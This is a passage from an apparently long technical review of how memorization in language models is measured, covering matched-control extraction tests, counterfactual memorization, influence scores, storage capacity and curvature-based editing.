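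If the passage that scored 0.02 were also unseen, it would be the same kind of passage as the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first only one time in 20. Researchers who claim memorization whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore make a false claim about at most 5% of unseen passages. They can also use a calibrated threshold instead of computing p-values. With these 19 controls and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the highest control score, 0.008, and a passage has to exceed it.

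A lower error rate requires more controls. With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20. For a target error rate α and *N* controls, the threshold is the *K*-th highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, *K* is 5. If a passage scores above the fifth-highest control, at most four controls match or exceed its score, so its p-value is at most (1 + 4)/5,001, just under 0.1%.

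The error rate applies to one passage at a time and is an average over different sets of controls. An auditor who tested 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% should expect about five false claims. The error rate also depends on how well the controls match the passage. If the controls are harder to predict than the passage would be if it were unseen, the threshold will be too low and researchers will make too many false claims of memorization. If some of the controls contain old text that the model saw, the threshold will be too high and researchers will miss real memorization.

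### How long a match has to be

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training cutoff. Every passage began with a 50-token prefix.

With greedy decoding and continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. It also reproduced 1.84% of the unseen passages, so prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. The comparison can't identify which matches were due to prediction. With continuations of 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the rate for unseen passages fell to 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single control passage that turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so even this rate was too high an estimate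 of what prediction alone could reproduce.

The probabilistic version shows that a probability means little without a comparison. For an error rate of 0.1%, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95, because the model could predict some unseen continuations almost perfectly. A 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089. A probability of 0.5 would therefore fail the test at 10 tokens but be more than 50,000 times the threshold at 50 tokens.

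At the same error rate, and after subtracting that rate from the results, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 1.06% of the training passages with 10-token continuations and 2.64% with 50-token continuations. Under greedy decoding, the standard test, exact matches instead became less common as continuations got longer. The 2.64% is more than three times the share of passages that greedy decoding reproduced, so the standard test would have missed most of the passages with evidence of memorization.

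A few bad controls can greatly change these results. A closer check found that 12 of the 5,000 supposedly unseen passages contained text from before the cutoff, and most had very high scores. At the strictest possible error rate, about 0.02%, removing those 12 raised the estimated rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06%. A date after the cutoff is therefore not enough to show that a passage is new.

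### Memorized but not extractable

To measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data. As a control for each, they used a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003), the control was *The Secret of Secrets* (2025), a novel in the same series. They scored every book with the method of the *Harry Potter* study, testing 50-token continuations in heavily overlapping windows.

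To set the threshold for each pair of books, the researchers first removed passages that the newer book had taken from older sources. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had almost certainly trained on. They then took the highest remaining score in the newer book and rounded it up to the next power of ten. Unlike the Wikipedia test, this method has no known error rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples from a larger population.

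The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was 10<sup>−21</sup>, which a 50-token continuation reaches when its tokens have a geometric mean probability of about 0.38. Nothing in Brown's newer novel scored higher, apart from the removed passages. Continuations above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. When the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold, the share was still 55.6%, so most of the result doesn't depend on borderline cases.

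The other books gave very different results. The share was 53.3% for Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct* had only one continuation above its threshold.

Matching books by author and series can't remove every difference between them. By the end of 2023, people had been reviewing, summarizing and discussing *The Da Vinci Code* for 20 years, while *The Secret of Secrets* had not yet come out. A model that had learned the older novel's plot from summaries might find its sentences somewhat easier to predict, even without memorizing them. Abstracted knowledge of the book could then be mistaken for verbatim recall. Knowing the plot is unlikely to account for the highest scores, but it might push some lower-scoring passages over the threshold.

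Most of the text that passes this test would practically never appear in an answer. A continuation with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model has memorized a text if the text's score exceeds the threshold from the matched comparison. The text is extractable only if the model would also almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

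In *The Da Vinci Code*, 12.3% of the text was extractable word for word with a 95% chance of success within 100,000 attempts. The share rose to 18.7% when the researchers allowed up to five token edits in each continuation. To be extractable within that many attempts, a 50-token continuation needs an average probability of about 0.81 per token, compared with 0.38 for the memorization threshold.

How much of the book can be extracted also depends on the method. The researchers replaced random sampling with a search that keeps many promising continuations at once and takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts. It recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, including 1.8% of the book that random sampling would probably not have reached in 100,000 attempts.

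Training-data attribution starts from a model's output, so only extractable text is likely to turn up as verbatim recall that needs a source. Text that the model has memorized but will practically never reproduce has still affected its parameters, and may affect other outputs in ways that this test can't detect.

### What the test can say about a source

When a passage passes a well-matched test, the best explanation is that the passage or a near-duplicate was in the training data and left a trace in the model. If researchers already know that the passage was in the training data, as they did with the Wikipedia entries, the test adds only evidence that it left a trace.

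A failed test shows much less. All 5,000 of the older Wikipedia passages were in OLMo's training data, yet at an error rate of 0.1% about 97% of them failed, even with 50-token continuations. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama's training data too. A failure may mean that the model kept nothing specific from the passage, or that a different prompt would have made the model reproduce it. The passage may still have taught the model something, since a Wikipedia entry could help a model learn a fact without enabling it to recite any of the entry's sentences.

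A passage's score doesn't show which document the model learned it from, because the score depends only on the model and the passage's wording. A famous paragraph may appear in the training data in a pirated e-book, in a review that quotes it and in an extract on a study site, and its score would be the same whichever of these the model had learned it from.

Liu's deletion experiment comes closer to identifying a cause, because it changed the training data. For the 40% of sequences that the retrained model still completed, removing all the exact copies together had no effect on whether the model recited them, because near-copies or general patterns were enough. For the other 60%, the deletion probably mattered, but the model might have failed to complete some of these sequences anyway. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the share of sequences a model could complete varied during a single training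 run, even without any deletion.

The fine-tuning experiment with damaged copies is the clearest case of verbatim recall without a single source. The model recited the text exactly, but no training example contained more than fragments of it. There were hundreds or thousands of these examples, so removing any one would probably not have changed the model's output.

A matched comparison uses the same model on different texts. Removal effects and a related measure, counterfactual memorization, come from comparing different models on the same text.

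## Memorization measured by removing the text

Counterfactual memorization is how much better models do on a text when it was in their training data than when it was not, averaged over many training runs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined it as follows. Write *x* for the text, *S* for a random part of the training collection, *A(S)* for the model that comes out of training on *S*, and *M* for a measure of how well that model does on *x*. Then

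$$\text{mem}(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[M(A(S),x)\,\big|\,x \in S\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[M(A(S),x)\,\big|\,x \notin S\big]$$

Here, *M* is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding tokens. If models trained with a text get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the text's score is 0.6.

Each text is its own control here, so there is no need to find other texts that are equally hard to predict, as a matched comparison requires. Models can predict the ten times table almost perfectly whether or not a particular copy was in their data, so that copy scores close to zero. A telephone number that appears in only one document can score much higher, because models trained without the document have no way to predict it. But a low score can also mean that the models failed to learn the text even when they trained on it, as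 often happens with garbled text, so it is worth checking the two averages as well as the difference.

A removal effect starts from the full collection, while counterfactual memorization uses random subsets of it. Random subsets require far fewer training runs, because each text is in the data of some models and missing from the data of others, so one set of models can score all the texts. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated that reasonably precise leave-one-out scores for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, and they used random subsets to reduce this to 4,000.

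### Why rare examples have to be memorized

The formula comes from work on classifiers, models that assign a label such as "bird" to an image. Classifiers often fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones. Standard theory treated this as a fault, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that classifiers must do it to reach the best possible accuracy. In his theory, a model has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the example but would probably have got it wrong without that example.

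Suppose a model is trained on *n* photographs, only one of which shows a certain unusual kind of bird, and the others don't help the model label it. If about one in *n* of all photographs shows this kind of bird, the model may well encounter it again, and memorizing the label will help. If the kind is far rarer, memorizing the label is practically useless. One picture isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a model can memorize the useful labels only by memorizing the useless ones too.

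Feldman calculated what it costs not to. Let *α* be the frequency of a kind of example. The expected increase in the error rate for each one-off example that the model gets wrong is

$$\tau_1 \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where the averages run over the frequencies of all the kinds. The chance that a kind appears exactly once among *n* examples is proportional to *α*(1 − *α*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so *τ*<sub>1</sub> is the average frequency of the kinds that appear once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. There *τ*<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/*n*. That is tiny for one example, but about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A learner that fails to fit them ends up about 7 percentage points above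 the lowest achievable error rate, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

The argument depends on a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a substantial part of the data. Feldman and Zhang tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test images, about 3% of the total, on which accuracy depended noticeably on at least one memorized training image. Of these, 1,298 depended on exactly one, and in most cases the two pictures were visibly alike. A single training example can therefore be responsible for an answer about something new, as well as for a recitation.

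Memorizing a label takes much less information than memorizing a passage, so the argument doesn't directly explain why language models recite text. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in text by training models on artificial languages with known grammars, from which they could generate unlimited new test strings. By the time a model was best at predicting new strings, it had already memorized some of its training strings, and nearly all of them in the most varied languages. They observed this in ordinary training, whereas Feldman proved a result about any learner under stated assumptions.

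### The original experiment

Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents from each of three collections: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. The models had about 112 million parameters, very small by today's standards, and each was trained for 60 passes over its data.

Odd-looking text scored highest, including tables, passages in several languages and an announcement entirely in capital letters (0.65). News reports of particular events scored in the middle, such as one about a Texas student's suspension from school (0.28). Two nearly identical automated notices about stock options scored only 0.04 each. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Extraction, by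 contrast, is more likely for text that appears many times in the training data.

The long training probably inflated some of these scores. After about five passes, the models started to get worse at predicting new documents. By the sixtieth pass, a model trained without a text was therefore likely to predict it less well than it had earlier, which widened the gap between models trained with the text and models trained without it. Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which compares the model trained with the text against the best result the other model reached at any point in training, so the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual one.

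### How redundancy defeats the score

Redundancy means that several training texts are each enough to teach the same thing. Suppose *k* texts state a fact, any one of them is enough for a model to learn it, and each enters a given training run with probability one half. Let *M* be 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Models trained with a particular text always know the fact. Models trained without it are ignorant only if the other *k* − 1 texts are missing too, which has a probability of 0.5<sup>*k*−1</sup>. The score of each text is therefore

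$$1 - \left(1 - 0.5^{\,k-1}\right) \;=\; 0.5^{\,k-1}$$

| Texts that state the fact | Score of each text | Runs in which the model knows the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 99.9% |

With five texts, the model knows the fact in nearly every run, yet each text's score is close to zero. Even the five scores together come to only 0.31. (Shapley values, which divide the whole credit among the contributors, would give each text one fifth.)

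The score also depends on how much of the collection each run uses, even when the texts and the fact stay the same. If each text enters a run with probability *r*, its score is (1 − *r*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>. Zhang and colleagues used a quarter of the documents, which would give each of the five texts a score of 0.32. Feldman and Zhang used 70% of their images, which would give each text a score of 0.008. If *r* is almost 1, as when a single text is removed from the full collection, the score is practically zero whenever there is a second sufficient text.

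Redundant texts need not be exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model on made-up sequences of 100 tokens and tested whether its loss distinguished them from similar sequences it had never seen. The test ranked a seen sequence above an unseen one 59% of the time after one copy and 90% of the time after ten exact copies, where guessing would give 50%. With one exact copy and nine copies that each had four tokens replaced, the rate was still 87%. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), copies with a tenth of their content changed keep 60–80% of the effect of exact ones.

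Following Tulving's distinction, Zhang and colleagues wanted models to have semantic memory without episodic memory, and they meant their score to detect the episodic kind. But it mainly detects whether a text is irreplaceable. If a model learned an obscure word from one dictionary entry, that entry could get a high score even if the model can use the word correctly in new sentences. Each of the many copies of the Sixth Amendment would score near zero, even for a model that recites it word for word. A low score is therefore compatible with both abstracted knowledge and verbatim recall.

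### The influence of every text on every other

Researchers can also use the same set of models to measure how a training text affects predictions of a different text. They group the models by whether they trained on the first text, then compare the groups' performance on the second. Zhang and colleagues call this difference counterfactual influence, and a text's influence on itself is its counterfactual memorization. One news report about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI had an influence of 0.12 on an almost identical report from another website. Most new texts received almost no influence from any single training document.

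In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used these scores to study redundancy directly. Their dataset had 1,500 short records, each a question with an answer. A thousand were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired once with its true answer and once with each of four versions of that answer that differed from it by one token. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, including each record in each copy's training data with probability one half. They then calculated the influence of every record on every other, this time as a reduction in loss.

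To measure recitation, they gave a model trained on all the records each question and compared its answer with the true one using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The averages were:

| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of generated and true answer (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

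The records with near-copies had about a third as much influence on themselves as the other records, but the model reproduced about five times as much of their wording. Ranking the records by counterfactual memorization would have put those most at risk of extraction at the bottom. The drop to a third is smaller than in the worked example, where five sufficient texts each score only 6% of what a single text would. In the experiment, one version of an answer wasn't enough to teach it fully, so each further version still reduced the loss.

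Most of this recitation was inexact. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model repeated nearly all of the reference answer, including the two names the inventor had considered and rejected, but it gave the wrong inventor and date.

The full distribution of influences on a record can reveal near-duplicates that the record's influence on itself does not show. In one example that Meeus and colleagues plot, the five largest influences on a record came from the record and its four near-copies. For unique records, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest. This ratio also picked out duplicates that nobody had planted. The team repeated the analysis on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Among the images with above-average influence on themselves, the one with the lowest ratio had a near-duplicate. The image's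 influence on itself was 0.6680, and the near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681.

This works for small groups of copies. If ten texts are each sufficient on their own and each is present half the time, only about one run in a thousand would lack all ten. A thousand models would then show hardly any influence from any of them, and the thousands of sentences about Warsaw would require far too many models. Looking at more pairs of texts doesn't help if each text's influence is too small to distinguish from noise.

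### Comparisons with fewer models

*TRAP* (2026) uses only two models, each trained on a different half of a collection. Each text is in only one model's training data, so the difference between the models on that text estimates its score at an inclusion rate of one half. The estimate is right on average, but any one pair of models also differs by chance, which is why Zhang and colleagues avoided single pairs. A random split also leaves redundant copies in both halves.

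Researchers can avoid the problem of copies by inserting the texts themselves. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. In each pair, one model trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text plus inserted passages, biographies and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. The team first deleted web documents that matched the insertions, so the ordinary model saw no exact copies of them.

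Repeated text was memorized less strongly in the larger collection than in one of 100 billion tokens. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed signs of having memorized them by the end, so a text's score depends partly on when it appears in training. The design can't be applied to a model that somebody else has already trained.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, need only the finished model and a sample of its training data. Their example is the prompt "The murder was committed by", after which a model might well write "John Doe". The name is a common placeholder, so a high probability is weak evidence that the model remembers a sentence containing both. They therefore check how likely the model is to produce the same continuation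 after unrelated prompts. If *p* is the original prefix, *s* the continuation and *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q<sub>c</sub>* are random prefixes from the training data, the prior-aware ratio is

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)}$$

A sequence counts as memorized if both *P*(*s* | *p*) and this ratio exceed chosen thresholds. The researchers used 5,000 random prefixes and set the threshold for the ratio by averaging it over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

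To test how well the ratio matches counterfactual memorization, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text, chose 50 sequences that ended in a name, and retrained without each sequence in turn. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71 and a rank correlation of 0.65. Some of this agreement is built in because, on the log scale the researchers used, both scores include the log-probability of the continuation under the original model. They recommend the ratio for ranking sequences rather than as a substitute for the full measure.

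In larger OPT and Llama models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences probable enough to count as memorized failed the second condition. Four-token names, many of them of famous people and places, failed most often. In a set of 50-token continuations from sequences that occur only once in the training data, about 40% also failed.

The accuracy of these percentages depends on the ratio's assumption that text the model could have predicted anyway is also fairly likely after random prefixes. This is reasonable for "John Doe", but "Problem 4, Problem 5" is easy to predict after "Problem 1, Problem 2, Problem 3" and very unlikely after most other prompts, so its ratio could be high without any memorization. Setting the threshold with stock phrases partly corrects for this, since their endings are also easiest to predict from their own beginnings, but a short list can't represent every kind of pattern.

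The ratio and the counterfactual score can also disagree about redundant text. Tiwari and colleagues found high ratios for some boilerplate, such as companies' terms and conditions, which appears word for word on many websites. Removing one copy would hardly affect the model, so that copy's counterfactual score would be low. Facts can produce the same disagreement. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Poland is" and an average of 0.0001 after random prefixes. The ratio would be 9,000 whether the model had learned the capital from one sentence or from thousands.

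## Cases between reciting a text and knowing what it says

A model that gives "Warsaw" a high probability after "The capital of Poland is" may only be able to finish that sentence. If it has abstracted knowledge of the capital, it should also answer correctly when a tester rewords the prompt ("In which city does Poland's government sit?"), reverses it ("Warsaw is the capital of which country?") or combines it with another fact ("Which river runs through Poland's capital?").

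The tests can give different results for the same fact. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model with this weakness might still express a fact in many wordings, as long as Poland always comes first. The tests also need checks, because a reworded question shows little if the training data contained the same rewording, and a wrong answer about the river may only mean that the model doesn't know the river.

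A model that recites a common software licence word for word may also be able to explain what the licence permits, because many web pages discuss licences. But it may not, and the recitation would look the same either way. A model can also extend a counting sequence such as "Problem 1, Problem 2" to new cases, even when the sequence matches a training document.

No rule gives a person's birth date, so the model must have learned it from some text, but it need not have kept the wording. A grammar rule, such as the one behind "the boy hurt himself", applies to new nouns and verbs, and there is no particular text to recite. Reversal has no clear meaning for such a rule, since the rule doesn't link two named things. Some grammar still has to be memorized word by word. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a model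 can form "jumped" by rule but has to memorize "went".

| | Matches a training text word for word | Works in new wordings or cases | A rule can supply the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Yes | Only if the model also learned the content | No |
| Counting sequence | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Birth date | Not necessarily | Depends on the training data | No |
| Grammar rule | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

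The counting sequence belongs with the licence if we sort by exact wording, but with the grammar rule if we sort by use in new cases. We can't put the birth date in either group until we know how the model learned it.

### When a model can use a fact it has stored

For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birthday, birth city and subject of study. This let them control every sentence in the biographies. They pretrained models on the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people, and then asked about the others.

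*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023) reports that when each person had one biography in one wording, the model answered only 9.7% of questions about the text correctly, even though it had fit the text. When each person had five biographies in different wordings, with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly.

Besides varied wording, mixing questions into pretraining also helped. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about some of the people, accuracy on the others rose above 85%, even when each person had only one biography. This matters for attribution because the added questions never mentioned the people in the test. Each person's biography supplied the birthday, and questions about other people helped the model give it as an answer.

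Newer models have a similar problem with facts they learn in fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models (roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters) on 1,000 facts at a time from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6% of a sample of questions about such facts. Afterwards, they answered at least 97% of the questions they had trained on.

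The researchers then asked questions that required two of the facts. For example, one model had learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and was asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. The models scored between 5% and 18% on these chained questions. They scored between 77% and 98% when asked to name something that two facts had in common, such as a protein that carries two particular drugs. That is an easier test of abstraction, because the model has already learned to give the same answer to each separate question. The high scores for memorization are also weak evidence of abstraction, since the memorization test reused the training questions.

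A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. To find out why the chains failed, Dai and colleagues copied the numbers for the thing asked about, such as "embryo", from one layer into another and let the model continue. In the smallest Qwen model, this raised accuracy on chains from 8% to 44%. The researchers concluded that the model had stored the facts, but in layers where its reasoning steps couldn't use them.

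The 44% is a lenient figure because it counts a question as solved if any of the 784 pairs of the model's 28 layers worked. Copying numbers from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 15%, but that control had just one attempt per layer. A change to the training method gives better evidence. Training the same model to make its middle-layer numbers resemble those in a later layer roughly doubled its accuracy on chains, from 8.5% to 16.6%, without any copying. The pair of layers was chosen in a pilot on a different model. The training made the facts easier to use, though most answers were still wrong.

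Whether a fact counts as usable also depends on the prompt. Asking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out its intermediate steps raised its accuracy on chains from 12% to 39%. A model that fails a combination test might therefore pass if asked to write out its steps, so a single failed prompt is poor evidence that it was reciting.

### Sorting word-for-word output

Other researchers have tried to sort exact reproductions into kinds. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) took their categories from everyday talk about human memory. People recite what they have seen many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and occasionally recollect something they saw only once.

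The team studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the standard extraction test, with a prefix and a continuation of 32 tokens each, and classed the memorized texts by simple rules:

- **Recitation:** the training data contain at least six copies, as with many licences and Bible verses.
- **Reconstruction:** the text repeats or counts upwards, like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
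- **Recollection:** everything else.

Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection's share grew from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest, so rare text made up more of what the larger models memorized.

Prashanth and colleagues argued that the categories are useful only if memorization depends on different things in each, and to some extent it did. Additional copies made a rare text more likely to be memorized, but beyond five copies they hardly mattered. An unusual prompt also raised the chance of memorization, except for counting and repeating text. The researchers' explanation is that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation in the training data, so the prompt can identify that continuation. A statistical model with separate equations for the three categories predicted memorization better than a single equation did. However, many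 of the rare texts it predicted would be memorized were not.

These categories describe the training data and the text, so they may not match differences in how the model produces the output. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) tests whether they do by examining attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier token while processing the current one. For a 64-token text, each attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) produces a 64-by-64 grid of weights. Repeated phrases appear as diagonal lines in the grid.

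The researchers trained small image classifiers on the grids to identify each text's category. They used three Pythia models and tested 54 ways of dividing up the texts, always keeping a separate class for text that the model had not memorized. They ranked each division by the F1 score of its worst class, which is high only if the classifier finds most members of that class and rarely includes other texts.

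The recite, reconstruct, recollect scheme had a minimum F1 of 64.7%. It did worst on recollection, where the classifiers labelled only two thirds of the texts correctly and mislabelled 18% as reconstructions. One of these mislabelled texts was a list of file paths from a software project, in which each line nearly repeats the one before. The list was not regular enough to count as reconstruction under the original rule, but its attention pattern looked much like that of a reconstruction.

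The best scheme, with a minimum F1 of 89.0%, divides memorized text into two classes, guesses and recalls. A text is a guess if it counts upwards, repeats, or shares at least about half its wording with the prompt, and otherwise it is a recall. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer classes, since chance performance is 33% for three classes and 25% for four. Dentan and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores so that chance is 0% and perfection is 100%. The new scheme then scores 83.6%, and the same calculation gives about 53% for the old one.

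Most of the gain came from merging recitation with recollection. That change alone, with the original rule for reconstruction kept, brought the score to 87.7%. The researchers conclude that heavy duplication doesn't produce a distinct attention pattern, and that models may only seem to memorize text seen a few times because of near-copies and unrecognized templates. The point about near-copies is plausible given Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, in which models completed many passages even after all exact copies had been removed.

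The rule for guesses selects texts that repeat themselves, and attention shows repetition directly, which helps explain the high score. The classifiers also used only attention weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's other main components, its MLP layers, take part in recall as well. The paper still separates memorized text with many copies from memorized text with few, so the newer scheme has not fully replaced the older one. An auditor needs the number of copies under either scheme, because it affects what deleting one would change.

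### How much a model can store

Another approach is to measure memorization in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, compare the model under study with a reference model that represents general knowledge. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the studied model gives to a text *x*, and *r*(*x*) for the probability that the reference gives it. The amount of what they call unintended memorization is approximately

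$$\text{mem}_U(x) \;=\; \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x),\,r(x)\}}{r(x)}$$

If the reference gives a text a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup> and the studied model gives it 2<sup>−60</sup>, the studied model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the reference predicts the text at least as well as the studied model, the score is zero. A counting sequence scores close to zero, as it should, because the reference also predicts it well.

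A memorized licence may also score close to zero. In the experiments on ordinary text, the reference model had trained on a much larger collection that included the studied model's data, so it could have memorized the licence too. The formula would then count the licence as general knowledge, like the capital of Poland. The measure isolates what a model took from its particular data, which isn't the same as separating verbatim recall from abstracted knowledge.

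Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure held for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens, which is too little to hold all of its training text but enough to hold many passages in full.

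When trained on ordinary text, the models memorized it until they reached capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model that can't store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common. When there was enough training text and none of it was duplicated, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they hadn't seen. But real training sets contain many duplicates, and Cooper and colleagues found clear evidence of memorization in OLMo 2 32B.

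Later work supports the idea of a limit more than it supports the exact figure. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added for fine-tuning. Capacity also depends on how often a model sees each fact. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates of 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100.

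Song and Ye also tested whether a model has to run out of capacity to memorize before it generalizes. They trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Small models with more than enough capacity to memorize the training answers still learned the rule at once. Song and Ye attribute this to speed, because these models could learn the rule faster than they could memorize an equal number of random answers. Larger models memorized faster, so they tended to memorize first and generalize later. The task is tiny and has no exceptions, but it shows that limited capacity is not the only reason a model abstracts.

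### Removing the parameters that recitation needs

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorization from other abilities by editing a trained model. Loss curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, the loss curves sharply in some directions, so a small movement along them ruins the model's prediction of that text. These directions differ from text to text, so when the curvature is averaged over many texts, directions that matter for only a few look nearly flat, while those that matter for many stay curved.

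The researchers estimated this average from about 20 million tokens. They divided the parameters in three layers of OLMo 2 7B into components and ordered the components by curvature. They kept those that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They then tested the edited model on several kinds of task without further training.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
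|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without such a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Recitation is also fragile simply because one wrong token spoils an exact match. If an edit left each of 48 tokens with a 93% chance of being right, only 3% of the passages would still match exactly. This can't explain the whole difference, though. The test on famous quotations required only eight tokens, and the edited model still completed just 16% of the quotations. The researchers had also chosen which layers to edit, and how strongly, partly by how well the edit suppressed recitation, so the last row of the table is less surprising than the differences among the other rows.

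Accuracy fell least on the common kinds of facts. The model's accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed, while its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. This fits the idea that facts that appear often in the training data come to rely on parameters that many texts share, though the researchers ranked the kinds of facts only roughly by frequency.

Arithmetic is harder to classify as recall or abstracted knowledge. In one word problem, the edited model repeated every step of the original's reasoning but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model might have memorized many sums instead of learning to add, or it might use a precise method that depends on rarely used parameters. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so a flat direction is not a reliable sign of rote memory.

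Work on image generators supports a limited link between curvature and memorization. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature, measured there with respect to the input, showed when a model as a whole had begun to memorize, but not how often it copied a particular image. For individual images, the researchers used the effect of removing the image from training. The evidence for the ordering of language tasks is narrower, since Merullo and colleagues tested only one family of language models.

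### Two mechanisms, a continuum or several kinds

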